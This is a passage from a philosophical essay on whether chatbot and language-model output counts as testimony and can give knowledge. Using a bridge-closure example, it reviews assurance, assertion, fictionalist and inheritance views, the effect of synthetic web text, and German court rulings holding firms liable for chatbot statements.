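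Bertha's case is harder for them to explain, because nobody before her in the chain knew about the deer. They could say that Henry is treating her words as a sign, as he might treat a barometer, and so isn't learning from testimony. But he listens to Bertha exactly as he listens to his other neighbours and may know nothing about her injury. It would be odd if a fact about her brain determined whether he was learning from testimony. They could also deny that Henry knows, because he is merely lucky that her two faults cancel out. That reply works for the newspaper's typing error, which happened once, but Bertha's faults cancel out every time. Her case is far-fetched, but it seems to show that a reliable statement can give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks.

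### A model in the middle of the chain

If models have no beliefs, as many philosophers think, then models A and B know nothing. On the strict transmission view, the user therefore can't learn the closing date from their testimony, however accurate they are. She might still come to know it by treating model B as an instrument with a good record.

The relaxed version gives a better result. The woman beside the bridge knew the date, and if the article, the summary and the training all preserved it, her knowledge can reach the user through two models that never had it. But the relaxed version covers only knowledge that is passed on. Suppose the article also said that the work would take three weeks, and model B answers that the bridge reopened on 4 June. If nobody reported that, there is no earlier knowledge to pass on, and the answer could be wrong because roadworks often overrun.

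*Testimony Without a Testifier* asks where the chain ends if the model, its developers and its training data all lack the relevant knowledge. The chain ends with the woman for 14 May and with nobody for a date the model made up, but the user sees the same kind of sentence in both cases. This also makes Burge's principle hard to apply. Burge could say that the true date comes from a rational source, since people originally reasoned about it. But the invented date is just as intelligible, so intelligibility can't help the user tell them apart.

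Lackey's view fits models most easily because it doesn't require the speaker to believe anything. The test is whether model B would have answered differently if the workmen had come a day later. If the later date would have passed through the article and the summary into model B's answer, the answer is like Bertha's report. It is like Jill's if model B would have produced a plausible date in May regardless.

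sotto voce suspects that AI output is closer to Jill's, because a model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. That doesn't follow. A digital thermometer shows every temperature in the same crisp figures, and its readings still depend on the temperature. A more useful test would be to ask model B for the closing dates of bridges that never closed. If it supplies them, its answers about bridges are worth little, including the correct ones. Because a model's reliability varies with the subject, the statement view gives no single verdict on it. And since Lackey also asks for some positive reason to trust the source, the user needs at least a rough idea of which subjects model B is good at.

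Lackey also requires hearers to be open to contrary evidence. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. When Kevin says truthfully that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it but doesn't know it, because no contrary evidence would have made him doubt it. Pretraining seems similar, since it raises the probability of whatever text comes next. On the strict transmission view, that could stop model B from knowing the date even if it had beliefs, but it matters less on the statement view, provided that model B's answers are still reliable and the user stays open to doubt.

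### When some of the text is synthetic

Default trust lasts until the reader encounters a defeater. Suppose a reader learns that a collection of text, such as the web pages in Common Crawl, includes many unlabelled pages that a model wrote. If this is a defeater at all, it discredits some of the sources rather than counting directly against any particular claim, and it is hard to say which sources.

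The mere possibility that a page is synthetic is not enough to discredit every page. Any speaker could be lying without showing it, and Reid and Burge knew this but still thought trust was the right default. If the possibility of a bad source were enough to defeat default trust, it would have been indefensible long before language models existed.

Some arithmetic helps here. If s is the share of synthetic pages, the chance that a claim on a randomly chosen page is false is

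s × (error rate of synthetic pages) + (1 − s) × (error rate of human pages)

Visokay and colleagues' estimate for crawlable pages puts s at 24 percent. If, for illustration, human pages get 2 percent of dates wrong and synthetic pages 10 percent, the overall error rate is about 4 percent, twice that of human text alone. A reader who believed a date from a random page would still be right about 96 times in 100. Burge's principle lets the reader accept the date unless there are stronger reasons not to, and for an idle question, a 4 percent error rate hardly seems to be such a reason.

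Graham explains that, for Burge, an entitlement requires a source to be reliable only in normal conditions, which for understanding language include the conditions in which people learned to talk. If conditions change and the hearer has no reason to suspect it, she keeps her entitlement. So a reader who has never heard of synthetic text may still be entitled to trust web pages, while a better-informed reader may lose that entitlement, as she would on learning of any other defeater. "None" is therefore the right answer only for people who don't know about synthetic text, or who have grounds for thinking that synthetic pages are about as accurate as the rest.

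The comparison between synthetic text and lying is also limited because liars usually want something. A hearer can be more careful when a salesman describes his own product, but a model can get a date wrong when nobody stands to gain. Some anti-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson, require hearers to watch for defeaters even while trusting by default. That is a sensible answer to Fricker's charge of gullibility, but it helps little when careful reading doesn't reveal which pages a model wrote.

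The most defensible answer is that the discovery defeats trust in part of the collection, and which part depends on what kinds of page the reader can tell apart. She can keep her default trust in a page that an archive captured in 2015, and probably in a notice on the council's own site. She has much less right to extend it to an anonymous website that summarises local news. Suppose models write 60 percent of such pages and get 30 percent of the dates wrong, while human writers still get 2 percent wrong. About 19 percent of the dates are then wrong, which is too many for her to take a date on trust if anything depends on it.

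Some honest human work will also lose readers' default trust. A retired engineer who writes an accurate, unsigned blog about local bridges, for example, loses it because his pages look like synthetic ones. To regain it, he has to supply the kind of reasons a reductionist would have asked for from the start, such as his name, a description of what he saw or a link to the council's notice.

A reader of web pages can sort them this way, but someone who asks a chatbot often can't. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a generated answer replaces the documents a search engine would have left her to compare. She can only guess what kind of page the answer probably came from. The capital of France appears in many texts older than any language model, so learning about synthetic text gives her almost no reason to doubt "Paris". But the closing date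 of a small bridge may have come from a single recent page that she can't identify. Even if the acceptance principle covers model B, her default trust in "14 May" ends when she learns how much of the web is synthetic, unless model B gives her a link to the newspaper.

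## The view that model output is not testimony

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about when the user may accept model B's testimony about the closing date. Some philosophers think that model B can't testify at all. If they are right, she can't believe "14 May" in the way she would believe a neighbour, though she might still learn the date from it in some other way.

Some philosophers deny that model output is testimony because they hold that a model can't take responsibility for a claim, others because they hold that it can't assert anything, and others because they hold that its sentences have no meaning. Each argument needs to be tested separately, since a philosopher can accept that model B's sentences are meaningful and still deny that it vouches for them.

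### Giving one's word

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, uses a pair of cases to argue that telling people things is a way of inviting them to trust you. In the first, a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it's noon. He gives her statement no weight, though he has no doubts about her watch. She has reason to feel slighted, because he has turned down her invitation. In the second, he ignores the same statement after merely overhearing her tell someone else. She has much less reason to feel slighted then, because she hadn't invited him to trust her.

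This is a version of the assurance view, according to which testimony gives a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, holds that such a reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Muddy boots in the hall are evidence that someone has been out, whatever their owner intended, but a speaker's words become a reason to believe because she freely takes responsibility for their truth.

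On Hinchman's account, the woman intends the man to gain access to an entitlement to believe that it's noon, and to gain it by recognising her intention. He acquires the entitlement if he then trusts her, though knowing that her watch runs fast, for instance, would defeat it. Burge's acceptance principle is too generous by this standard, because it covers anyone who understands a statement, including people who only overhear it.

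The woman also takes on a responsibility. If someone challenges the man about the time, he can turn to her for a reason, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him. Speakers sometimes decline this responsibility. In another of Hinchman's examples, someone corrects a companion about the history of the Liar Paradox, then adds, "But don't take my word for it", and names a book to consult. She still asserts the correction, but she withdraws the invitation to trust her. Many chatbots carry a notice that they make mistakes and that users should check important answers, which amounts to the company saying "don't take my word for it" about everything the chatbot tells them.

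Model B can generate the words "I promise you it was 14 May", but on the assurance view they are testimony only if somebody takes responsibility for their truth. Leighton holds that models are highly sensitive to the norms of language but can't take on a commitment and answer for it. An assurance theorist who accepts this will say that nobody has told the user when the bridge closed.

It doesn't follow that she can't know. In *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, Benjamin McMyler argues that the reason for belief comes from the responsibility a speaker assumes, then adds, a few pages from the end, that the speaker must also be competent and reliable. In his review, Hinchman objects that this added condition alone seems to connect the testimony with the truth. He still believes that the relationship between speaker and hearer can explain how testimony gives knowledge, but not using only what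 McMyler's book provides.

The difficulty is serious for anyone who wants to use the assurance view against chatbots. A man who earnestly vouches for dates he half remembers takes on as much responsibility as a careful archivist, but he is a much worse guide to when the bridge closed. If the user wants the right date, a missing track record should worry her more than a missing assurance. Lackey judges testimony by the reliability of the statement, so on her view the missing assurance would matter very little.

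### Assertion and sanctions

A different argument concerns assertion, the act of stating that something is so. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current systems can't perform it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the argument in detail, and its premises are roughly these:

1. A system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which means that they are supposed to be true or informative.
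2. It can assert only if those it interacts with can sanction it for what it puts out.
3. They can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
4. Nothing is good or bad for current systems, because they have no interests.

A model that has only been pretrained does not satisfy premise 1, since the only function of its outputs may be to continue a text in a probable way. Fine-tuning for correctness can give the outputs a descriptive function. It may also provide most of what premise 3 requires, because users notice how often a chatbot is right and their ratings shape its later behaviour. The argument therefore depends on whether losing credibility is bad for the system.

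Butlin and Viebahn defend this requirement with the example of a thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and their verdicts affect how it works, but it seems absurd to say that they are punishing it or that it asserts anything. To have interests, they suggest, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. Greater accuracy or fluency therefore wouldn't answer the argument, and the dispute over model B would be about whether it cares about anything.

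Williams and Bayne reply with the example of a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today, from which her parents work out that she went to the zoo. Losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, yet she seems much closer to asserting something than a thermometer does. They conclude that the capacity to assert comes in degrees. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that toddlers don't quite assert things either. But then their argument shows less about the user than it first seemed to, because the toddler's parents have plainly learned where she went.

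### Speaking through a machine

Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which one party makes an assertion through another. Williams and Bayne illustrate the idea with a case from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and the request she voices in the shop is his. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two arrangements that might count as proxy assertion. Someone who reads out a script is a conduit, and only the person who supplied the script asserts anything. A spokeswoman who is free to choose her words makes her own assertions about what her employer believes, and people can sanction her if she gets that wrong. To make those assertions, she must meet the same requirements as any ordinary speaker, so if the main argument is sound, a chatbot can only be a conduit.

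In the bridge story, the owner of the website may have read model A's summary, found it satisfactory and published it as his own report. If so, he has asserted that the bridge closed on 14 May, although a model chose the words. An organisation can also endorse a system's outputs in advance. Williams and Bayne describe a case from Green and Michel in which a police department uses a system to issue traffic fines and endorses every fine the system issues.

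Nobody read model B's answer before it reached the user, and nobody has said in advance that they stand behind everything it generates. Williams and Bayne therefore doubt that a general-purpose chatbot is usually anyone's proxy. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, makes a similar point with an imaginary home assistant sold by Amazon. Amazon owes the owner an apology if he orders chocolate and gets socks, but Löhr thinks it would be odd to hold Amazon to the assistant's remark that the sun is shining when it's actually raining.

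Part of Löhr's case is that the assistant keeps learning in the owner's home, so its maker can say that it needs more time. That excuse doesn't work for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases. Whether an operator is legally responsible is a separate question. But Löhr is right that nobody at the company chose to claim that the bridge closed on 14 May. He concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to cover chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers the first option.

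Under proxy assertion, the website's synthetic summary can be testimony because a person adopted it, but nobody adopts model B's answer, which may be just as accurate, until the user repeats it.

### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless because chatbots meet none of the conditions for meaning in the theories he considers. Some of these theories require a speaker who intends to communicate. Others require a speaker who follows conventions and could have done otherwise, or whose words have the right causal history. Mallory wants to explain how people can still learn from chatbots without being deluded.

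Mallory answers that users play a game of make-believe. When an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended. The banana is a prop, an object that determines what people are supposed to imagine. Mallory thinks a chatbot's text is also a prop, and that the user imagines a character has answered her.

People can learn about the real world from some games of this kind. Those who hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagine Italy as a boot, and so learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people use a pocket calculator similarly. They treat the marks on its screen as an answer, although the calculator doesn't know what a number is, and they can trust the answer because the marks reliably correspond to the right sums. He calls what chatbots provide "quasi-testimony".

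Someone can also pretend that a Ouija board is answering their questions and learn nothing from it. A chatbot differs from the board in how it produces its answers, but Mallory does not say which chatbots deserve trust, leaving that to further work. His account therefore allows that the user can learn the date from model B, but it gives her no reason to think the date is correct.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots as fundamentally like calculators, except that chatbots are more convincing props. They think chatbots are closer to speakers than calculators are, in substance as well as appearance. It is also doubtful that meaning depends so heavily on whoever produced the words. Mallory himself mentions a case from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who imagines using a written note he has found to ask for a quarter, then learning that spilled ink produced it. Cappelen thinks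 it would be preposterous to deny that he had asked for a quarter.

Make-believe also can't explain what people learn from web pages when they don't realize that a model wrote the text. The user knows that model B is a chatbot, so perhaps she is playing along. But a reader who finds model A's summary on the website and assumes that a journalist wrote it isn't pretending. Mallory accepts that such a reader is mistaken about what she is reading. He compares her to someone who believes that the film *Fargo* is based on true events and also comes to believe, correctly, that Fargo is in North Dakota. Philosophers disagree about whether that viewer knows where Fargo is. Readers who mistake model output for human writing are common, because so many web pages contain unlabelled model-written text.

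### The person missing behind the text

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, is about what people owe each other when they publish. TsviBT argues that readers should care what thought process produced a text, even if a different process could have produced the same words. On this view, readers want writers to stake some reputation on their claims, so that readers can learn whom to trust about what. They also want to ask questions and hear how the writer's thinking changes. TsviBT describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and concludes that people shouldn't share model-written text as though someone had written it.

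A commenter tests this with two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a claim about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a whole number. The other contains Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model invented both, the number is still as valuable because anyone can check it, but the accounts are worthless, whether or not readers could have detected the model.

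This is the best comment on the essay because it shows that the missing person matters more when readers depend more on somebody having been there. They depend on that for the bridge date almost as much as for the veterans' memories, since they can't check the date by examining the sentence. Unlike many of those memories, though, the date may also appear in a council record.

Another commenter compares publishing a model's text to hiring a ghostwriter. Anyone who publishes such text takes responsibility for words they didn't write and may not have read closely. This is a good reason to be careful, but it also suggests that the text can become the publisher's own testimony, much as in proxy assertion. TsviBT anticipates this objection and argues that people who have really investigated a subject could write something better themselves. That may be true, but a statement its publisher has checked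 is still testimony, even if it is dull.

Commenters also disputed the essay's claim that no mind behind the text is investigating anything. One pointed out that GPT-5 could already look things up and correct its own work. TsviBT answered that the claim was about the kind of investigation that produces new concepts. But looking something up is enough investigation for a fact like the date of a roadworks closure.

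### Reading a model like a thermometer

If model B isn't a witness, the obvious alternative is to treat it as an instrument. Mallory quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who regards an instrument's readings as answers to questions and calls the instrument reliable if it would tend to answer correctly. An instrument needs the kind of record a reductionist would ask of model B, but it doesn't need interests or a reputation to lose.

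A thermometer measures one quantity by a process that people understand, so its maker can test it at a few temperatures and have good reason to trust it at those in between. No comparable rule connects model B's accuracy about one bridge with its accuracy about the next.

A more basic difference is that the air in a room acts directly on the thermometer, while the bridge never acted on model B. Model B's answer depends on a web page about a newspaper article about what a woman said. Unless someone has tested the model's answers against actual bridges, a user who treats model B as an instrument still has to decide whether to trust the newspaper, which is an ordinary question about testimony.

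Chatbots also do things that no thermometer does. Williams and Bayne note that chatbots defend and explain their statements, withdraw them when corrected, and switch between stating facts and making up stories. The user has to judge which of the last two model B is doing, whereas a thermometer only gives the temperature. She can also ask model B for reasons, but doubting its answer, unlike doubting a thermometer's reading, may change it. For example, a chatbot sometimes apologises for a correct date and supplies a wrong one.

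### Passing a challenge back

Suppose the user tells a neighbour that the bridge closed on 14 May, and he asks how she knows. If she read it in the newspaper, she can say so. He can then ask the reporter, who can refer him to the woman beside the bridge, and that woman can say she saw the barriers. Each person either gives a reason or refers him to their source, until he reaches someone who was there.

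*The epistemic significance of address* (2013) argues that when people are challenged on a belief they got from a speaker, they may refer the challenge back to her only if she was addressing them. Those who overheard her must defend the belief themselves. By that standard, crawling the web for training text resembles eavesdropping, because newspapers write for their readers and websites for their visitors. An eavesdropper can still learn a fact, such as a date, but he can't hold the speaker responsible if it is wrong.

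How model B can answer the neighbour's question depends on where it got the date. If it found the website by searching, it can give a link, and the question passes to the website's owner. If the date came from training, model B may answer "according to local news reports". That may well be true, since closing dates usually come from local news. But model B produces this explanation in much the same way as it produced the date, without a record of sources to check it against. Model A was better placed because it had the article in its context window and could have quoted the relevant line.

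People also fail to answer such questions. Hinchman points out in his review that a liar, or a sincere speaker who can't meet a challenge, is still obliged to meet it. The hearer can therefore blame the speaker for failing and trust her less next time. On the assurance view, model B never had that obligation, so the last person who gave her word must answer the question. If the user told her neighbour flatly that the bridge closed on 14 May, she is answerable for the date even though she can't support it, but if she said that a chatbot had given her the date, she vouched only for what she saw on her screen.

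Being unable to trace a claim to its source is a worse problem than having nobody to blame for it. TsviBT imagines that David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If David asks them both how they know, he may find that each is relying on Eve, so he has only one source. He can't discover this if Carol and Bob each got the story from a chatbot that can't identify its sources.

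Errors are also harder to correct. A reader who complains to the newspaper may get it to print a correction, and the reporter may be more careful next time. If the user marks model B's answer as wrong, the developer might use her rating to train a later model, but her complaint won't reach the website, so the next crawler will find the same date there. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes making outputs answerable to grounds that people can challenge, instead of to confidence alone. For the bridge, those grounds could simply be the newspaper's sentence and a link to it.

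A defender of chatbots can reply that people often repeat things without vouching for them, as when they pass on rumours, quote each other or read notices aloud. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compares quoting and reciting with reading aloud, where the reader must say what is printed but needn't have a view on whether it is true. A secretary who reads her employer's message over the phone doesn't vouch for it, but her listener can still learn from it.

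The reply is right that testimony can pass through a link that doesn't vouch for it. But this doesn't make model B's answer testimony, because the secretary who reads out someone else's message isn't testifying either. Her listener also knows that the message is someone else's and whom to contact about it, while model B's user may know neither.

Even people who vouch for a claim often can't say where they learned it. Not knowing the source rarely matters for well-known facts, which anyone can confirm elsewhere, but a user who doubts the closing date of a small bridge may need to find the one newspaper article that reported it or someone who saw the barriers.

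## The view that model output is testimony of a new or derivative kind

If model B can't give its word and isn't much like a thermometer either, its answer needs another description. Several philosophers have tried to find one that keeps part of the idea of testimony.

### A separate category for chatbots

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, accepts most of the case against chatbots as witnesses. They have no intentions, they can't bear responsibility for what they output, and they can't betray anyone's trust. He concludes that philosophers built their theories of testimony around people, and he proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, to sit beside the ordinary one. An output belongs to it under three conditions:

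1. The output states a claim, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI generated the claim and software delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. Receiving it feels to the hearer much like being told something by a person.

Model B's answer, "14 May", meets the conditions. It states a claim when read with the user's question, and nobody at the developer wrote or approved it. It meets the third condition because reading it on a screen is much like reading a text message from a friend. That condition is a matter of degree, and a talking humanoid robot would meet it more fully.

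Model A's summary is a more awkward case because the website's owner chose to publish it. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Bell (2026) illustrates the problem with a student who gives an essay question to several language models and hands in the answer she likes best. Her professor realises that a model wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because a person picked the text, it may not count as AI-testimony, even though the category ought to cover such cases. The same problem arises for any model-written page that someone looked over before posting.

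The second condition also makes an odd distinction between cases of retrieval. When Freiman's phone reads out a message from his brother, he counts it as his brother's testimony. By the same reasoning, if model B finds the article and quotes its sentence about the bridge, the user has the newspaper's testimony, but if model B rewords the sentence, she has AI-testimony, even though she has learned the same fact from the same article.

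A more serious weakness is that the conditions leave out reliability. Freiman's full definition of gaining knowledge by AI-testimony adds only that the claim must be true. Suppose model B would have given some date in May for any bridge. Its "14 May" would still meet every condition, but the user would have only a lucky guess. The definition works better for picking out a class of outputs, with a separate theory of when to believe them. Freiman also holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for the truth of its output. He admits that so many people contribute to a chatbot's answer that it is hard to say which of them is responsible, and leaves that problem for later work.

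### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies beliefs by what the hearer does with an answer, whatever the source is. A user who reads "14 May" and believes that the bridge closed on 14 May takes the answer at face value, and so regards the chatbot as a testifier. A user who draws some other conclusion from the answer regards the chatbot as an instrument, just as someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is about 1:45.

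People sometimes treat what another person says as evidence of something other than what was said. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend shares shortly before the Great Depression and took this as a sign that he should sell. Doing this with a chatbot is easier and less rude. Suppose users notice that model B tends to give the date an article appeared instead of the date of the event. When it answers "15 May", they can work out that the bridge probably closed on the 14th. This works only if model B's errors are consistent, which Iizuka calls stability. Many people can test the same chatbot and share what they learn about its quirks, although they may have to start again when the company changes the model.

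For answers taken at face value, Iizuka gives a simple formula. Let *a* be the chance that an output is true, and *b* the chance that the hearer judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The chance that a belief she forms this way is true is then

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If *a* is 60 percent and *b* is 90 percent, the result is about 93 percent, so a discerning reader can get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. But her discernment doesn't help with the bridge, because the wrong date looks exactly as plausible as the right one. That puts *b* at about 50 percent, and the formula gives 60 percent, the same as the chatbot's own accuracy. Iizuka also doubts that the filters people use on one another work on chatbots, which may not show the same signs when they are wrong.

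This classification identifies what the user needs grounds for. It doesn't settle whether model B testified, because two users can take the same answer in different ways.

### Reasoning as if the model were a witness

Bell thinks philosophers can make progress without settling that question. He is sceptical of new categories like Freiman's, because naming a kind of output doesn't tell anyone when to rely on it. He proposes reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier, then keeping only the conclusions for which the comparison holds. His test for a good comparison comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The person and the AI must share some observable features, and in the person those features must give rise to whatever one wants to learn about. There must also be no known difference between the two that would prevent this from happening in the AI.

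Suppose model B outputs 14 May and a rival chatbot outputs 16 May. Someone choosing between two human experts would consider their track records, what other experts think, and any interests that might bias them. These things matter because they affect who is likely to be right, and they have close counterparts for chatbots. Bell also allows adjustments to the human side of the comparison. For instance, if both chatbots give 14 May, the right comparison may be with two people who read the same newspaper.

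This is a sensible account of what people mean when they talk loosely about trusting a chatbot. But Bell concedes that it gives little direct help with questions about a model's inner workings, such as what a model must be like before its output can justify a belief. Whether to believe "14 May" is partly such a question, because it depends on how the date got into the weights, and human witnesses don't learn dates that way.

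### What a model inherits

Another group of views starts from the training text. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues have argued that large models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which let people draw on what others have learned. On this view, model B is no more a witness than a library is. Its output is a kind of summary of many people's words, and whatever authority it has comes from those people. This account fits "Paris" better than "14 May", because the date rests on one woman's report.

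Brett Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a text-trained model inherits the products of testimonial practice, such as reports, records and corrected mistakes. It doesn't inherit the standing of a testifier, because it neither takes responsibility for a claim nor trusts other speakers as an ordinary hearer does. On this account, the model's output is derivative testimony when it gets some support from human testimony in this way, even though the model vouches for nothing.

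The support depends on the output being answerable to the fact it states. Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect whether the output appears, or whether anyone accepts or withdraws it. The newspaper's date for the bridge is answerable in this sense, because a resident who noticed a mistake could complain and the paper could print a correction. A model trained on the paper inherits this answerability only if the effects of such corrections survive training.

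Reynolds explains the condition with the example of propaganda. Writers of propaganda also revise their work, but to please an audience or follow the party line. Their revisions can leave patterns in the text as lasting as those left by careful measurement, and a model will pick up either. So someone must have corrected the training text against the facts, not just written it, and those corrections must still affect what the model generates.

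Even then, the inheritance stops when training does. Reynolds's term for the ability to detect and repair new errors is **corrective control**. A model has it only as part of an arrangement, meaning the model together with the records, tools and people connected to it for a particular task. Suppose the council postpones the reopening of the bridge, and model B can search the council's website. The arrangement has corrective control over the reopening date if it has five features:

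1. **Target access:** news of the change reaches it, because the council has updated its notice and the search finds it.
2. **Detectability:** something in the arrangement, perhaps the user, can register that the notice and the answer disagree.
3. **Independence:** the notice doesn't merely repeat the error, as a second copy of the website's summary would.
4. **Attribution:** the disagreement is specific enough to show what needs changing.
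5. **Effective uptake:** the answer can then improve in time to be of use.

All five features have to work together. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly reports when it has drifted, and people who ignore every alert. The first four features are present, but the reading never improves. Chatbots often have corrective control only briefly. A user who shows model B the council's notice may get a better answer, but the weights don't change, and the next user gets the old date. Training against an automatic checker, such as a program that tests code, also involves corrective control while it lasts. Afterwards the model keeps the benefit of the old corrections but can't make new ones unless someone reconnects it to a checker.

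Reynolds predicts from this that letting a medical chatbot look up guidelines should improve its answers to questions the guidelines cover, but not to questions that require measuring something about the patient. Giving it a measuring tool should do the reverse. He has so far tested his method of analysis only on simulated data, which he accepts can't show that the method is right about real systems. He also accepts that the simpler theory that models do better when they have the relevant information makes the same prediction about the chatbot. But the distinction between inheriting old corrections and being able to make new ones doesn't depend on those experiments, and it is the most useful idea in any of these accounts.

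It is harder to apply to a single claim. Nobody corrected the bridge date, because the reporter got it right. The date's support must come from the fact that someone would probably have corrected a mistake, and that helps model B only if the correction would have reached it. Suppose the newspaper had printed 15 May and corrected it the next day, but the website had summarised the first version and never updated its page. Model B might then have learned the wrong date even though the newspaper corrects its errors promptly.

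### What a model says about itself

Petruzella (2025) argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people already treat chatbots as testifiers, but only when it suits them. They check a chatbot's factual answers, argue with it, accept its corrections and cite it. But if it outputs "I find this problem interesting", they say it is only repeating patterns from its training. Training also produced its answer about the date of the Battle of Hastings, which nobody dismisses for that reason, and shaped its denials of having feelings, which people are quick to accept. Petruzella takes no position on whether models have inner states, but objects that people who dismiss such reports in advance would never find out.

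Petruzella considers an objection close to Reynolds's view. Historians studied the evidence about Hastings and wrote down what they found, and models were trained on their writing. According to the objection, nothing similar connects a model's reports of its feelings to any feelings it has, because the people who wrote the training text were describing their own. Petruzella replies that a person's report of pain isn't backed by a public record of this kind either, and we accept it because we think people have access to their own pain. The dispute is over whether models have comparable access.

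The objection still justifies most of the difference in treatment. A model's report about itself inherits no support, so it deserves little weight until there is evidence that such reports are connected to what happens inside the model. Petruzella cites early interpretability research into whether such a connection exists. But he is right about denials, because they inherit no support either.

### Whether the company is the speaker

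On the proxy assertion view, nobody in the bridge story had adopted model B's answer as their own. Courts have been more willing to hold someone responsible for a chatbot's output. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its website's chatbot had answered yes when asked whether the company's managing directors, doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither is. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had been trained only on the company's own texts, which never called the two men specialists.

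The court still attributed the answers to the company. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with customers and thought the company had enough control over it, since the company had easily stopped the false answers after a consumer association complained. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a 2024 Canadian decision also rejected the defence that a chatbot is a third party. The summary describes the doctors themselves as liable, but according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the defendant was their company. The court had allowed an appeal, so its ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

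A liability ruling doesn't show that the chatbot testified, or even that the company did. German unfair competition law covers business conduct, including what a company does through software, so the court didn't need to find that anyone intended or believed the answer. The Hamm case does resemble testimony in that the harm came from people believing a statement. The court also rejected the company's argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, and said that many people put particular trust in a machine's answer. But this concerns how customers take the answer, and on the assurance view, the company would have told them that its directors were specialists only if it had invited them to take its word for it.

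The ruling affects how far a customer should trust such a chatbot. A company that is held responsible for false statements has a reason to prevent them, and outsiders have a way to force a correction. In this case the correction was narrow. The company instructed the chatbot to reply neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and filtered the word out of its answers. In Reynolds's terms, the complaint gave the arrangement corrective control over one claim and perhaps no others.

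Aesthetify's chatbot was also answering questions about Aesthetify, while model B's developer has nothing to do with the bridge. A second German case is closer to the bridge example. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google after one of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The overviews use their own wording, they include claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The first two reasons suggest that the statement is Google's rather than that of the websites it draws on. The third supports holding Google liable whoever the speaker is.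 A wrong closing date rarely harms anyone enough to bring a case, so developers will seldom face legal pressure over answers like model B's.

### When the training text is itself model output

Reynolds states his condition for text that people wrote, but it extends to model-written text without much change. Human authorship alone does not satisfy the condition, as the propaganda example shows. The condition depends on whether corrections somebody made by checking against the facts still affect what the new model generates.

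If model A summarised the article faithfully, the newspaper's support for the date can pass to model B through the summary. The summary adds no further support, because model A couldn't check the date.

Now suppose model A had added that the bridge reopened on 4 June, though the article gave no such date. Human testimony would still have influenced that sentence, because thousands of reports about other roadworks shaped how model A completes such a story. But nobody checked the date against the facts about this bridge. Model B would inherit the influence of those reports without any support for the date, and pretraining would adjust its weights towards both dates in the same way.

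Developers often select the synthetic text they train on, and this can act as a new round of correction, whose value depends on what they check the text against. If they keep only the mathematical proofs that a proof checker accepts, or only the closure dates that match the council's records, the new model learns from text that has passed a check ordinary web pages may never have had. Such text can be better supported than the human text it replaces. But if they keep whatever reads clearly, or whatever another model rates highly, they are correcting the text towards clarity or high ratings. This resembles the propaganda case, though nobody involved wants to mislead anyone. Repeating this selection over several models could make the account of the bridge easier to read each time without making the date any more likely to be right.

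To know how much support "14 May" has inherited, the user would have to find out when someone last checked the date against the bridge or a good record of it, and whether that check still affects the answer. Once the date has passed through two or three models, the developers may not know either.

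## What retelling and repetition do to the weight of a report

By the time the user read "14 May", the date had passed through the woman beside the bridge, the reporter, model A and model B. John Locke's *Of the Degrees of Assent*, a chapter of his 1690 *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, argues that a claim loses support each time someone retells it. Locke took the idea from the courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of a copy, however trustworthy the people who vouched for it.

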